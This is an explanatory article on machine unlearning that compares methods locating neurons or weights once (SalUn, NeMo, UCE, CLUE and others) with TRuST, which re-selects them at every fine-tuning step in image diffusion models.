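# Re-selecting neurons during fine-tuning to remove knowledge from neural networks

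## Removing knowledge from a network, and how a neuron's influence is measured

Machine unlearning removes something a trained neural network has learned, such as one person's records or the ability to draw nudes, without retraining it from scratch. Many unlearning methods first locate the parts of the network that carry the unwanted material, then change only those parts. Most of them search once, before changing anything. A newer group repeats the search during fine-tuning, on the grounds that the influential parts change as the network does, so a list made at the start becomes outdated. The clearest example is TRuST, a method for image generators due to be presented at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026.

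Judging that case takes some groundwork: what a "part" is, how anyone measures its influence, and what changing it involves.

### What unlearning asks for

The usual set-up divides the training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduces TRuST, sets three requirements for editing an image generator. The edited model must reliably stop producing the target, it must still produce good images for harmless prompts, and the edit must require little computing time and data.

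The problem is hard because retraining takes so long. A developer can always remove the forget set from the training data and train again, and researchers treat the resulting model as the gold standard. But Mansi and colleagues put retraining an image generator at 150,000 hours, against 0.25 to 0.72 hours for TRuST on a single A100 graphics processor. Their appendix gives two to four hours per experiment, which is still a more than ten-thousandfold difference. Even for a small image classifier, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, measured 43 minutes for retraining and under three for their own method.

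People want unlearning for several unrelated reasons, the first of which was privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and machine-learning researchers commonly assume that this right extends to models trained on the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this reading is still disputed. Copyright holders want their characters and styles removed from image generators. With language models, the worry is often dangerous knowledge. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, test their method on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. For image generators, the standard test case is nudity.

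These reasons reflect two different goals, which Bogen and colleagues insist on separating. Removal means that the forget set no longer has any effect on the weights. Suppression means that the model no longer outputs the unwanted content, whatever its weights hold. Neither goal guarantees the other. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data and retrain, and the generator might still draw something very like Spider-Man because it generalises from other material. Conversely, an output filter hides a person's data without changing the weights.

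They also warn that a model is not a database, so nobody can point to the entry for a person and delete it. Methods that locate knowledge assume that the strongest reading of this warning is wrong. They need only a set of weights that matters much more for the target than for everything else.

### Weights, gradients and the masked update

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A neuron is one small part of that calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for those inputs. Papers on unlearning use "neuron" loosely. Mansi and colleagues call a single weight a "concept neuron", whereas Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) use the word in its ordinary sense in *SIMU*, a method for language models. "Unit" is a safer word for whatever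 a method selects, from one weight to a whole layer.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model performs. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives how steeply the loss rises when that weight alone increases slightly. Each training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that has already been trained, usually with a new loss. In unlearning, the loss typically has two parts, one that falls as the model loses the target knowledge and one that rises if it gets worse on the material it should retain.

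A mask restricts the step to chosen units. It is a list of ones and zeros, one per weight, and the update rule becomes:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (mask × gradient)

The multiplication goes entry by entry. Take four weights, a learning rate of 0.1, and a mask that admits any weight whose gradient has a size of at least 1:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
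| Old weight | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 2.0 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New weight | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Only weights 1 and 3 change. Without the mask, the other two weights would have shifted to −0.21 and 0.07, and thousands of such small shifts are one way an edit can damage abilities it should have preserved.

Re-selection differs mechanically from a fixed mask only in that the mask is recomputed. Now suppose that the gradients at the second step are 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and 1.2. A fixed mask still updates weights 1 and 3, although weight 4 now has by far the largest gradient. A recomputed mask drops weights 1 and 3 and selects weight 4, which moves to −0.02.

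The toy example uses the same gradient to choose the weights and to update them. Real methods often use two gradients. For example, Fan and colleagues choose weights using the gradient of a loss on the forget set alone, then train with a loss that also covers the remaining data.

Masking only the current gradient can let supposedly frozen weights move, because most optimisers follow a running average of past gradients and many also shrink every weight slightly at each step. Agarwal and colleagues apply their mask at three points in each step: to the running average, to a running estimate of the loss's curvature, and to the final update. Their mask is fixed, but a changing mask makes the problem worse because a weight that has just left the mask still has a running average from the steps when it was included.

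### Three ways to score influence

The size of the gradient is the score that takes the least compute, because one backward pass gives it for every unit. A large gradient means that a small change in the weight changes the loss a lot, so the weight matters. SalUn and TRuST both choose weights by this score.

A gradient is only a local slope, though. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a unit's activation in a language model, and found two ways the estimate can miss units that matter.

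Saturation can make a gradient-based estimate of a unit's effect far too small. Some functions inside a network are S-shaped, flat at both ends. On the standard logistic curve, the slope at an input of 10 is about 0.000045. Extrapolating from that slope to an input of −10 predicts a change of 0.0009, but the real change is almost 1. Cancellation can also distort the estimate. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues worked with activations, but a weight's gradient comes from the same backward pass and can be misleading for the same reasons.

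A second kind of score uses activation size, which is how strongly a unit responds to the material in question. Muhamed and colleagues apply it to features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they divide the average squared activation over the forget set by the same average over the retain set. A feature whose average squared activation is 4.0 on the forget set and 0.5 on the retain set scores 8, while a feature with 4.0 on both scores 1 and is not selected.

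They prove that squared activation tracks a feature's causal influence, under what they call standard assumptions. Outside those assumptions, a highly active unit need not be important. If later layers multiply its output by weights near zero, it can fire on every forbidden prompt and barely affect the answer. The score also cannot rank single weights, because they have no activation. Agarwal and colleagues multiply the activation by the gradient, which they take at evenly spaced points as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. This should catch some units whose effect has levelled off at that value, because the path crosses the steep part of the curve.

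The most direct test of a unit's influence is ablation, which means switching the unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what changes. Ablation involves no approximation, but it takes a separate run of the model for every unit, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the language model Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The result also depends on whether the activation is replaced with zero, an average, or the value from another prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these replacements as different doses of the same intervention.

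Ablation can understate a component's influence because other components may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer in a language model causes another to increase its effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences it must complete with the correct one of two names. Three attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, help produce the correct name. In the intact model, that name leads the other by a margin of 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes the margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate, so the ablation score makes the three heads look unimportant.

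Backups can escape all three kinds of score. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, and differ only once the primary units are gone. In their GPT-2 experiment, the best score from the intact model ranked a true backup above an ordinary head 66.5% of the time. This rose to 76.7% for a gradient score taken after the primary heads were removed, and to 94.1% for a comparison of each head's ablation effect before and after the removal. The experiment switched heads off and involved no fine-tuning, so it is only suggestive for unlearning. It does give a reason to re-select neurons, but re-selection only repeats the measurement, which found backups much less reliably than comparing the two states.

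### Text-to-image diffusion models

TRuST edits diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. In training, engineers add random noise to a picture and have the network predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each of a few dozen steps. Stable Diffusion, the open model that Mansi and colleagues edit, works on a compressed version of the picture.

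The text prompt steers the prediction through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token. Each cross-attention layer then has three weight matrices. The query matrix turns every location in the picture into a query vector, while the key and value matrices turn every token into a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares each query with all the keys, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and hands each location the corresponding mix of values:

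attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax produces the shares. With the prompt "a dog on a beach", a location where the dog is forming might draw mostly on the value vector for "dog". The three matrices connect the prompt to the image, so many concept-erasure methods edit only these, and TRuST also looks for its weights there.

### How researchers measure success

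Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that still make the model produce the removed content. If 12 of 200 prompts produce a nude, the rate is 6%. A detector program (NudeNet, in the case of nudity) counts these outputs, so its mistakes affect the rate. The rate also depends on the prompts, since those optimised against the edited model are a much harder test than those from a pre-existing list.

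Two measures assess how well the model still generates images after an edit. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far an image-recognition network's outputs for a batch of generated images are from its outputs for a batch of real ones. Lower is better, and erasure papers often report only the change from the unedited model. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, using a pair of networks that place pictures and their captions close together. An edit should leave the score unchanged on harmless prompts and lower it on prompts for the target. TRuST also uses the CLIP score to choose its weights, so for that method a low score on the target is weaker evidence of erasure than a detector's result.

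Forget accuracy and retain accuracy are the model's scores on the forget set and on the retain set, and an edit has to be judged on both. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA2-7B with and without their mask on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. With the mask, the model answered 20% of the forget questions exactly, compared with 10.25% without it. Its retain accuracy was 78%, compared with 72.25%. The mask preserved more of the knowledge meant to be kept but also left more of the knowledge meant to be removed, so which edit is better depends on how much that remaining knowledge matters.

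Lower forget accuracy is not always better. Fan and colleagues had an image classifier forget a random tenth of its training pictures, and a model retrained without those pictures still classified about 95% of them correctly. Any method that pushes the figure well below 95% has therefore damaged the model rather than matched retraining. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. Some papers instead report "unlearning accuracy", the share that the model gets wrong, so a high value corresponds to a low forget accuracy. When the goal is to suppress content such as nudity, an image generator should produce none of it.

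### What "dynamic" means

"Dynamic" can describe three different practices. Re-selection, the subject here, rescores the units and rebuilds the mask during training, after every step or every few steps. A weaker form selects units only once per edit. SalUn, for example, computes a new mask for each forget set but keeps it fixed throughout training. Muhamed and colleagues' Dynamic SAE Guardrails changes no weights and instead decides at run time, for each incoming text, whether to suppress the features it has linked to the forget set.

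## The case for finding the neurons once

Searching once saves a lot of computing time. Fan and colleagues build SalUn's mask from a single gradient over the forget set and reuse the mask at every later training step. Rescoring the weights with a separate loss at each step would add a backward pass every time. Slower searches, such as ablation, would take far too long to repeat hundreds of times.

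A fixed mask also limits in advance how much of the network fine-tuning can damage. If the mask admits 1% of the weights, the other 99% stay unchanged. A method that picks a new 1% at each of 100 steps could change every weight if its picks never overlapped. The picks may well overlap a lot, but nobody knows how much until training ends.

A short list of neurons is also easy to inspect. If an edit changes four neurons, an engineer can check which prompts activate them, guess what else might break, and undo the edit by restoring a few saved values. This is much harder when an edit changes a billion weights.

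These advantages matter only if the unwanted knowledge is stored in a few places. Methods that change a few units once, without any training, provide some of the best evidence that it can be.

### One-shot edits that delete or shrink units

The bluntest approach is to delete the neurons and stop there. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call this selective pruning and use it to take whole skills out of language models. They run the model on a forget set and a retain set, record how strongly each neuron responds, and define its importance on a dataset as the average size of its activation there. Each neuron's score is then a ratio, much like the one Muhamed and colleagues use for autoencoder features:

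score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Pochinkov and Schoots rank the neurons by score and delete the top few per cent by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. They tried three other measures of importance, such as how often a neuron's activation is positive, but found its average size the most reliable.

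In their main test, they removed coding ability while trying to preserve performance on the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they had filtered most of the code. For the largest model, OPT-6.7B, next-token accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. Reducing code accuracy by 80% reduced general-text accuracy by 20%, which is a large unintended loss.

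Removing a narrower target did much less harm to the model's general performance. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. In LLaMA 2 7B, a single deletion of 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

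How well this works depends on the model's training. In OPT-1.3B, pruning feed-forward neurons opened a gap of up to 59.6 percentage points between the accuracy lost on code and on general text, compared with 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were almost the same, at 46.2 for feed-forward neurons and 46.6 for attention neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect the difference comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, which OPT's developers used in the feed-forward layers and Pythia's did not. They had expected dropout to make neurons more redundant and so harder to separate, but found the opposite.

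In most of their selective pruning experiments, however, Pochinkov and Schoots repeat the search. They delete 2% of the neurons, recompute all the scores on the damaged model to catch backup units, and then do the same again. They also tried deleting all the selected neurons at once, using a single set of scores, and report that repeating the search was only slightly better. This small difference gives some support to the view that one search is enough.

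Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup introduced in 2023, shrinks weights instead of deleting neurons. It measures each weight's importance by its average squared gradient, once on the forget set and once on the full training set. If the importance on the forget set is more than a chosen multiple of the importance on the full set, the method multiplies the weight by the ratio of full-set importance to forget-set importance. With a multiple of 10, a weight that scores 4.0 on the forget set and 0.2 on the full set shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while one that scores 4.0 and 1.0 stays the same.

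Pochinkov and Schoots compared dampening with their own method, pruning, on an image classifier trained on 100 classes of object. Both methods reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 88.9% with dampening and to 89.4% with pruning. For mushrooms, dampening again reduced accuracy to zero, while pruning left it at 3%.

SLUG, by Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), edits only one layer. It computes the gradients of a forget loss and a retain loss once, then looks for a layer where the forget gradient is large relative to the weights and points in a direction that hardly affects the retain loss. It tries several step lengths to see which removes the target without breaking much else, then moves the layer a single step of that length along the forget gradient.

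### Neurons behind memorised images

The most striking claim about small numbers of neurons concerns memorised pictures. When Stable Diffusion v1.4 gets the caption of certain training images, it draws the same picture whatever random noise it starts from. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, use that sameness to search for the neurons responsible. Their method, NeMo, works on one caption at a time:

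1. Measure memorisation. Run only the first denoising step from several random starts, and subtract the starting noise from the model's prediction each time. Compare the results in pairs with a standard image-similarity score that runs from −1 to 1. The caption counts as memorised if the highest score reaches 0.428, which is the average for ordinary captions plus one standard deviation.
2. Collect candidates. For each neuron, work out how many standard deviations its activation on this caption lies from its average on ordinary captions. Switch off every neuron that is more than five away. If the model still produces near-identical results, lower the bar by 0.25, add the most active neurons in each layer, and try again until the similarity score drops below the threshold.
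3. Discard the bystanders. Switch one layer's candidates back on while leaving the rest off. If the score stays below the threshold, none of them were needed, so drop them. Then do the same for each remaining neuron individually.

The search covers only neurons in the cross-attention value matrices in the first half and the middle of the denoising network. Hintersdorf and colleagues had found that blocking value layers later in the network made little difference, and that blocking key layers often made the picture stop matching the prompt.

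In a test on 500 memorised captions, NeMo selected a median of four neurons for captions that reproduce a training image exactly and 21 for those that reproduce only the composition. Without step 3, the medians were 26.5 and 674.5. Switching off the selected neurons cut the similarity between exact copies and their originals from 0.83 to 0.09, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80.

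In 28 cases, blocking a single neuron was enough. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exactly memorised captions. Image quality hardly changed even when the team blocked 750 neurons at once. Blocking one or two neurons is about as small and easy to inspect as an edit can be, although later researchers dispute that it removes the memorised image.

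The paper itself also gives some reasons for caution. About a third of the composition-only captions involved 50 neurons or more. Hintersdorf and colleagues also think the neurons they found trigger the copying and other layers carry it out, in which case much of the information about the picture remains in the model after the edit.

NeMo handles individual pictures, but most people who want unlearning want to remove concepts. Later work has extended neuron removal in that direction, and Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, remove several concepts at once without any training. Their "neurons" are single weights. They score a weight by its size, the strength of its input, and how closely that input matches the output it feeds into. They measure this score with prompts that name the concept ("a golf ball on the table") and with prompts that describe only the surroundings ("a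 table"). The concept's final score for that weight is:

max(0, average with the concept − average without it − standard deviation without it)

If the averages are 5 and 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the weight's score is 1.5. Subtracting the standard deviation screens out weights whose response to the surroundings alone is erratic. Deng and colleagues combine the scores from all the denoising steps, so that a weight that spikes briefly scores lower than one that responds throughout.

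To remove ten concepts, the method deletes every weight on any of the ten lists, except the few that appear on most of them. Those few recur because they contribute to almost every picture, and Deng and colleagues found that deleting every listed weight badly damages the images. The method deletes under 0.3% of the weights, and Deng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on objects, artistic styles and nudity.

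### Rewriting cross-attention with a formula

Another family of one-shot methods chooses where to edit based on the model's architecture, without scoring weights. These methods edit the key and value matrices of cross-attention to change what a word means.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute the new matrices directly. Their method, UCE, takes a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. Each concept is an embedding c, the vector that the text encoder produces for it. For each concept in E they choose a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for "nudity", and calculate the output v* that the old matrix gives for the replacement. They then look for the matrix W that minimises:

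Σ over E of ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ over P of ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

The left-hand sum is small when each unwanted concept produces its replacement's output. The other is small when the concepts on the preserve list produce the same output as before. This is ordinary least squares, so setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the answer:

W = (Σ over E of v*cᵀ + Σ over P of W_old ccᵀ) (Σ over E of ccᵀ + Σ over P of ccᵀ)⁻¹

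Suppose the old matrix has one row, (3, 1), so the embedding (1, 0) gives 3. The edit should change that output to 1 while preserving the outputs of (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 1 and 4. No choice of two weights achieves all three outputs, so the formula gives a compromise, W = (1.67, 1.67). The outputs are then 1.67, 1.67 and 3.33, each 0.67 away from its goal.

The right-hand matrix in the formula has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the whole space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, gives the objective with an extra term that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

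The calculation takes less than a minute and needs no pictures or training loop. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, and checked the results with an image classifier. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of the pictures, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine objects rose from 78.2% to 79.8%, even though none of them were on the preserve list. After erasure with ESD-u, a fine-tuning method, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of the pictures, and recognition of the others fell to 63.2%.

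Nudity was harder. UCE reduced the number of nude images by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u, although it changed harmless pictures less.

They also tested how many artists the method could erase at once from a list of 1,000, while preserving the rest of the list:

| Artists erased | CLIP score on ordinary captions | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
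| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Quality is stable up to about 100 artists and has collapsed by 500. The formula included 1,000 names in every edited model, so the length of the list cannot explain the collapse. The old matrix already produces the outputs that must be preserved, and the collapse comes from the growing number of outputs that have to change.

Another limitation of UCE, which follows from the algebra, is that embeddings outside its erase list may still produce the old output. In the small example, the edited matrix gives the original value of 3 for the embedding (1.8, 0). RECE, a 2024 follow-up, tries to fix this. After a UCE-style edit, it uses a formula to calculate an embedding that makes the edited model produce the erased concept's old output. It adds that embedding to the erase list, edits again, and repeats the cycle several times. Each cycle searches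 again for dangerous inputs but edits the same matrices.

Researchers have mostly extended UCE to handle more concepts or make smaller edits. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), MACE removes up to 100 concepts by combining closed-form edits with small trained adapters, and EMCID handles more than 1,000 changes. *Empty SPACE* applies UCE's formula repeatedly to get a sparse matrix. Unlike UCE, LocoEdit localises the concept and edits only the layers and heads most responsible for it. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, along with LocoEdit, because neither needs retraining and both work with different model designs.

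### Fine-tuning behind a fixed mask

A one-shot edit has to get the new weights right the first time. In fine-tuning, later steps can correct earlier errors, so a natural compromise is to locate the weights once and then train only those. SalUn is the standard example.

Fan and colleagues motivate their mask by analogy with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. A short calculation also supports it. Let g be the gradient of the forget loss at the original weights θ₀. If each weight i moves by a small amount Δᵢ, the loss becomes approximately:

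loss(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ loss(θ₀) + g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + …

Suppose that only k weights may move, each by at most δ. The largest increase available is then δ times the sum of the k largest gradient sizes, so the best weights to pick are the ones with the largest gradients. SalUn does this with a threshold γ:

maskᵢ = 1 if |gᵢ| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

The forget loss here is the model's ordinary training loss, calculated on the forget set. For a classifier, this is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and for a diffusion model, it is the error in predicting noise. By default, Fan and colleagues set γ to the median gradient size, which puts half of the weights in the mask. For gradients of 2.0, 0.1, −1.5 and 0.3, the median size is 0.9, so the mask includes the first and third weights. They also tried a softer version without a strict cut-off, but it did worse.

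Training then relies on relabelling. For a classifier, each forget-set picture x gets a random wrong label y′, and the model learns from the loss:

average over the forget set of CE(x, y′) + α × average over the remaining data of CE(x, y)

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and y is the correct label. The constant α sets how much weight the remaining data gets. An image generator has no labels to scramble, so SalUn scrambles the connection between prompt and picture instead:

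average of ‖ε(xₜ | c′) − ε(xₜ | c)‖² + β × ordinary training loss on the remaining data

Here xₜ is a noisy picture, ε(xₜ | c) is the noise the model predicts when the prompt is c, and β plays the same role as α. To erase "church", the loss pushes the prediction for "church" towards the prediction for another prompt, such as "golf ball".

In one test, a classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training pictures. SalUn's accuracy figures and its score on a privacy attack differed from those of a retrained model by 1.15 points on average, compared with 2.26 for the best competing method. When the classifier had to forget half of the data, SalUn's average difference grew to 2.65 points, still the smallest of any method tested. Like Gandikota and colleagues, Fan and colleagues also erased objects from Stable Diffusion. A classifier found no trace of the erased object in 99.82% of SalUn's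 pictures, compared with 99.40% for ESD.

SalUn searches only once, but its mask can cover half of the network, so the edit can be large and hard to inspect. Much of the later work tries to make the mask smaller or more discriminating.

Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) present DEL, which resets the located weights, in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*. They choose the weights separately from the training method, so that they can combine the two in different ways. They found that rules which ignore the forget set, such as always editing the last few layers, could forget well or preserve accuracy but not both.

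For a better rule, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues drew on earlier work by Maini and colleagues, who traced where classifiers memorise individual pictures. Maini and colleagues' procedure multiplies each weight by its gradient, adds up the results for each channel (a group of weights that together detect one pattern), and resets the channel with the largest total. It repeats this until the model misclassifies the picture. Running it separately for every picture in a forget set would be slow, so Torkzadehmahani and colleagues devised a faster version.

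Multiplying the gradient by the weight suits DEL because the product estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero, and DEL makes roughly that change when it resets the selected weights before fine-tuning them. SalUn's score estimates the effect of a small step. SalUn also starts from values that still encode the forget set and has to train them away, whereas DEL discards them immediately. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues report that DEL beats SalUn at a range of mask sizes and on three image datasets.

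*SIMU: second-order updates.* Agarwal and colleagues apply the idea to language models. Their attribution score, with β for a neuron's normal activation and m for the number of steps up to it from zero, is:

score = (1/m) × Σ over steps and examples of β × (gradient of the loss with respect to the activation)

This approximates how much the loss changes when the neuron goes from off to on. A neuron that helps the model give the right answer lowers the loss, so the formula as printed would give it a negative score and is presumably missing a minus sign. SIMU selects every neuron that scores above a set fraction of the highest score in its layer, so it selects few neurons in a layer where one scores far higher than the rest.

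The updates are "second-order", which means that they take account of curvature as well as slope. In simplified form:

step = learning rate × clip(m / max(γH, ε), 1)

In this formula, m is a running average of a weight's gradient, H is a running average of the gradient's square and serves as the curvature estimate, and γ and ε are constants that keep the division stable. The clip limits the ratio to between −1 and 1. For example, suppose two weights have an average gradient of 0.2 and γ is 1. If the first weight's gradient is steady, H is 0.04, the ratio is 5, and the clip reduces it to 1. If the second weight's gradient varies enough that H is 2, the ratio is 0.1, and the weight moves a tenth as far. This makes the steps smaller where the gradient is unreliable, but the curvature estimate is rough. Agarwal and colleagues hope that restricting the updates to relevant neurons will limit the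 harm from its errors.

The mask's benefit varies a good deal between models and benchmarks. On LUME, a benchmark that includes invented personal details and short stories, LLaMA2-7B gave no correct answers about the forget set with or without the mask, but it scored 71.5% on retained knowledge with the mask and 62.1% without. On TOFU, which tests knowledge of invented authors, the mask made LLaMA2-7B retain more but forget less. It made the smaller OLMo-1B forget more but retain less, with correct answers falling from 22.75% to 10.25% on the forget set and from 78% to 75.5% on the retain set.

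Agarwal and colleagues think LLaMA2-7B gains more overall because its knowledge of the forget set is stored in fewer neurons. SIMU's mask covers only some of the weights that change, since the attention projections remain fully trainable.

Some units matter to both the forget set and the retain set, but a single mask doesn't distinguish them from units that matter to only one. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to use logic to separate the two kinds. It extracts a circuit for each set, which is the smallest network of connected components that reproduces the model's behaviour on that data. CLUE's "neurons" are the components in these circuits, such as the query matrix of one attention head, so they are far larger than SIMU's.

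Chen and colleagues work out whether the inputs to each component combine like an AND gate, where all of them have to be active, or like an OR gate, where one is enough. They translate the forget circuit and the retain circuit into a logic problem, in which each component is assigned a 1 to keep it or a 0 to remove it. The assignment has to switch the forget circuit off while leaving the retain circuit on.

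Suppose the forget circuit is "A and B" and the retain circuit is "B and C". Removing A breaks the forget circuit and leaves the retain circuit intact. If the forget circuit is instead "A or B", breaking it requires removing both A and B, but the retain circuit needs B, so no assignment of neurons to keep or remove satisfies both goals. CLUE labels B a conflict neuron, A a forget neuron and C a retain neuron. A standard logic solver finds the assignment with the fewest conflicts.

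Some components add up their inputs, so they act as neither AND gates nor OR gates. CLUE treats them as OR gates in the forget circuit and AND gates in the retain circuit. Both choices are cautious, because they require removing every contributor to the unwanted behaviour and keeping every contributor to the useful behaviour. They probably also produce more conflicts.

CLUE fine-tunes in two stages. For one pass through the data, it trains only the forget neurons, using only the forget loss. For the next five passes, it trains the conflict neurons on the forget and retain losses together. Chen and colleagues tested this on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions and on toxic replies, and report better forgetting and better retention than earlier localisation methods, with fewer weights changed. CLUE is probably the most careful attempt to choose the right neurons at the start, and repeating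 its selection at every training step would take a lot of computation.

### Two shared assumptions

All of these methods rely on the initial selection being complete enough. The edit leaves whatever the search misses unchanged, or in UCE's case still mapped to its old output. The search is most likely to miss dormant backup units. NeMo goes further than a gradient score because it switches its candidates off together and checks that the copying has stopped, but it checks only the caption it used for the search.

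A larger mask partly solves this problem. SalUn selects half of the weights, so it is less likely to miss something important than a method that selects 0.3%. But each weight added to the mask reduces the protection that made a fixed mask attractive.

The other assumption is that the selection stays valid as the weights change. The calculation behind SalUn's mask holds only for small changes from θ₀, and fine-tuning may make much larger ones. One-shot edits have the same problem, because they score each unit while the others are still in place and then change many of them together. UCE's formula is exact for the matrix it edits, however large the change, but it doesn't account for how later layers will respond when several matrices change at once.

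For fine-tuning, the assumption requires the weights that mattered most at the start to remain good enough places to make the edit, even if the gradients change and other weights come to matter more.

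## The case for choosing neurons again at every step

Mansi and colleagues think the first selection soon stops being good enough. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to forget a concept, the set of weights with the most influence on that concept changed after every update. Their method, TRuST (Targeted Robust Selective fine-Tuning), therefore builds a new mask at every step.

### Why the influential weights change

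If fine-tuning works, it reduces the influence of the weights it updates, so they fall in the ranking and others rise to the top. Suppose weight A adds 5 points to a picture's resemblance to a dog and weight B adds 3. A fixed mask that contains only A can remove at most 5 of the 8 points. A method that re-selects weights once A's contribution has fallen below 3 will find B and can remove the rest. Backup components would give re-selection a further advantage.

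Re-selection helps most when the mask is small. A larger fixed mask that contained both A and B from the start could also have removed all 8 points. SalUn's default mask is large enough that it probably includes many weights that only start to matter later.

Measurement noise may also explain some of the change. TRuST computes each mask from a batch of about five newly generated images, and another five would give somewhat different gradients even if the weights had not changed.

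Mansi and colleagues also object that SalUn scores weights using the error in the model's noise prediction at a random denoising step, which they say has no real connection to the concept. A weight could strongly affect that error because it controls, for example, the texture of the background. TRuST instead uses the CLIP score between the finished picture and the prompt. This requires generating pictures before each update, so a single step takes 16 to 23 seconds on average.

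### Building the mask

Each round of TRuST has five stages:

1. Generate pictures from a prompt that names the concept, using the model as it currently stands.
2. Calculate the CLIP score between the pictures and the prompt.
3. Find the gradient of that score with respect to the weights in the query, key and value matrices of cross-attention, and ignore the signs.
4. Select every entry that is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
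5. Take one training step that changes only the selected entries, then go back to stage 1 with the edited model.

In symbols, with g for the gradient, μ for the mean of the gradient sizes and σ for their standard deviation, the rule in stage 4 is:

maskᵢ = 1 if |gᵢ| > μ + ξσ, and 0 otherwise

The constant ξ sets how many standard deviations above the mean an entry must be, and Mansi and colleagues use 2. If nine of ten weights have a gradient of 0.1 and the tenth has a gradient of 1.1, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The threshold is then 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8, and only the tenth weight exceeds it.

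This rule is much stricter than SalUn's median threshold, because at most a fifth of any list of numbers can be more than two standard deviations above its mean.

The threshold also moves with the gradients. Suppose training cuts the tenth weight's gradient from 1.1 to 0.11 and leaves the others at 0.1. The mean is now 0.101, the standard deviation is 0.003 and the threshold is 0.107, so the mask still selects the tenth weight even though it barely differs from the rest. An empty mask is therefore not a reliable sign that the concept is gone, so the procedure runs for a set number of steps, which someone has to choose.

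Unlike several of the one-shot methods, TRuST scores weights only on the target. A weight that helps generate every image can therefore have a large gradient for "dog" and enter the mask, and TRuST relies on the training loss to prevent the resulting damage.

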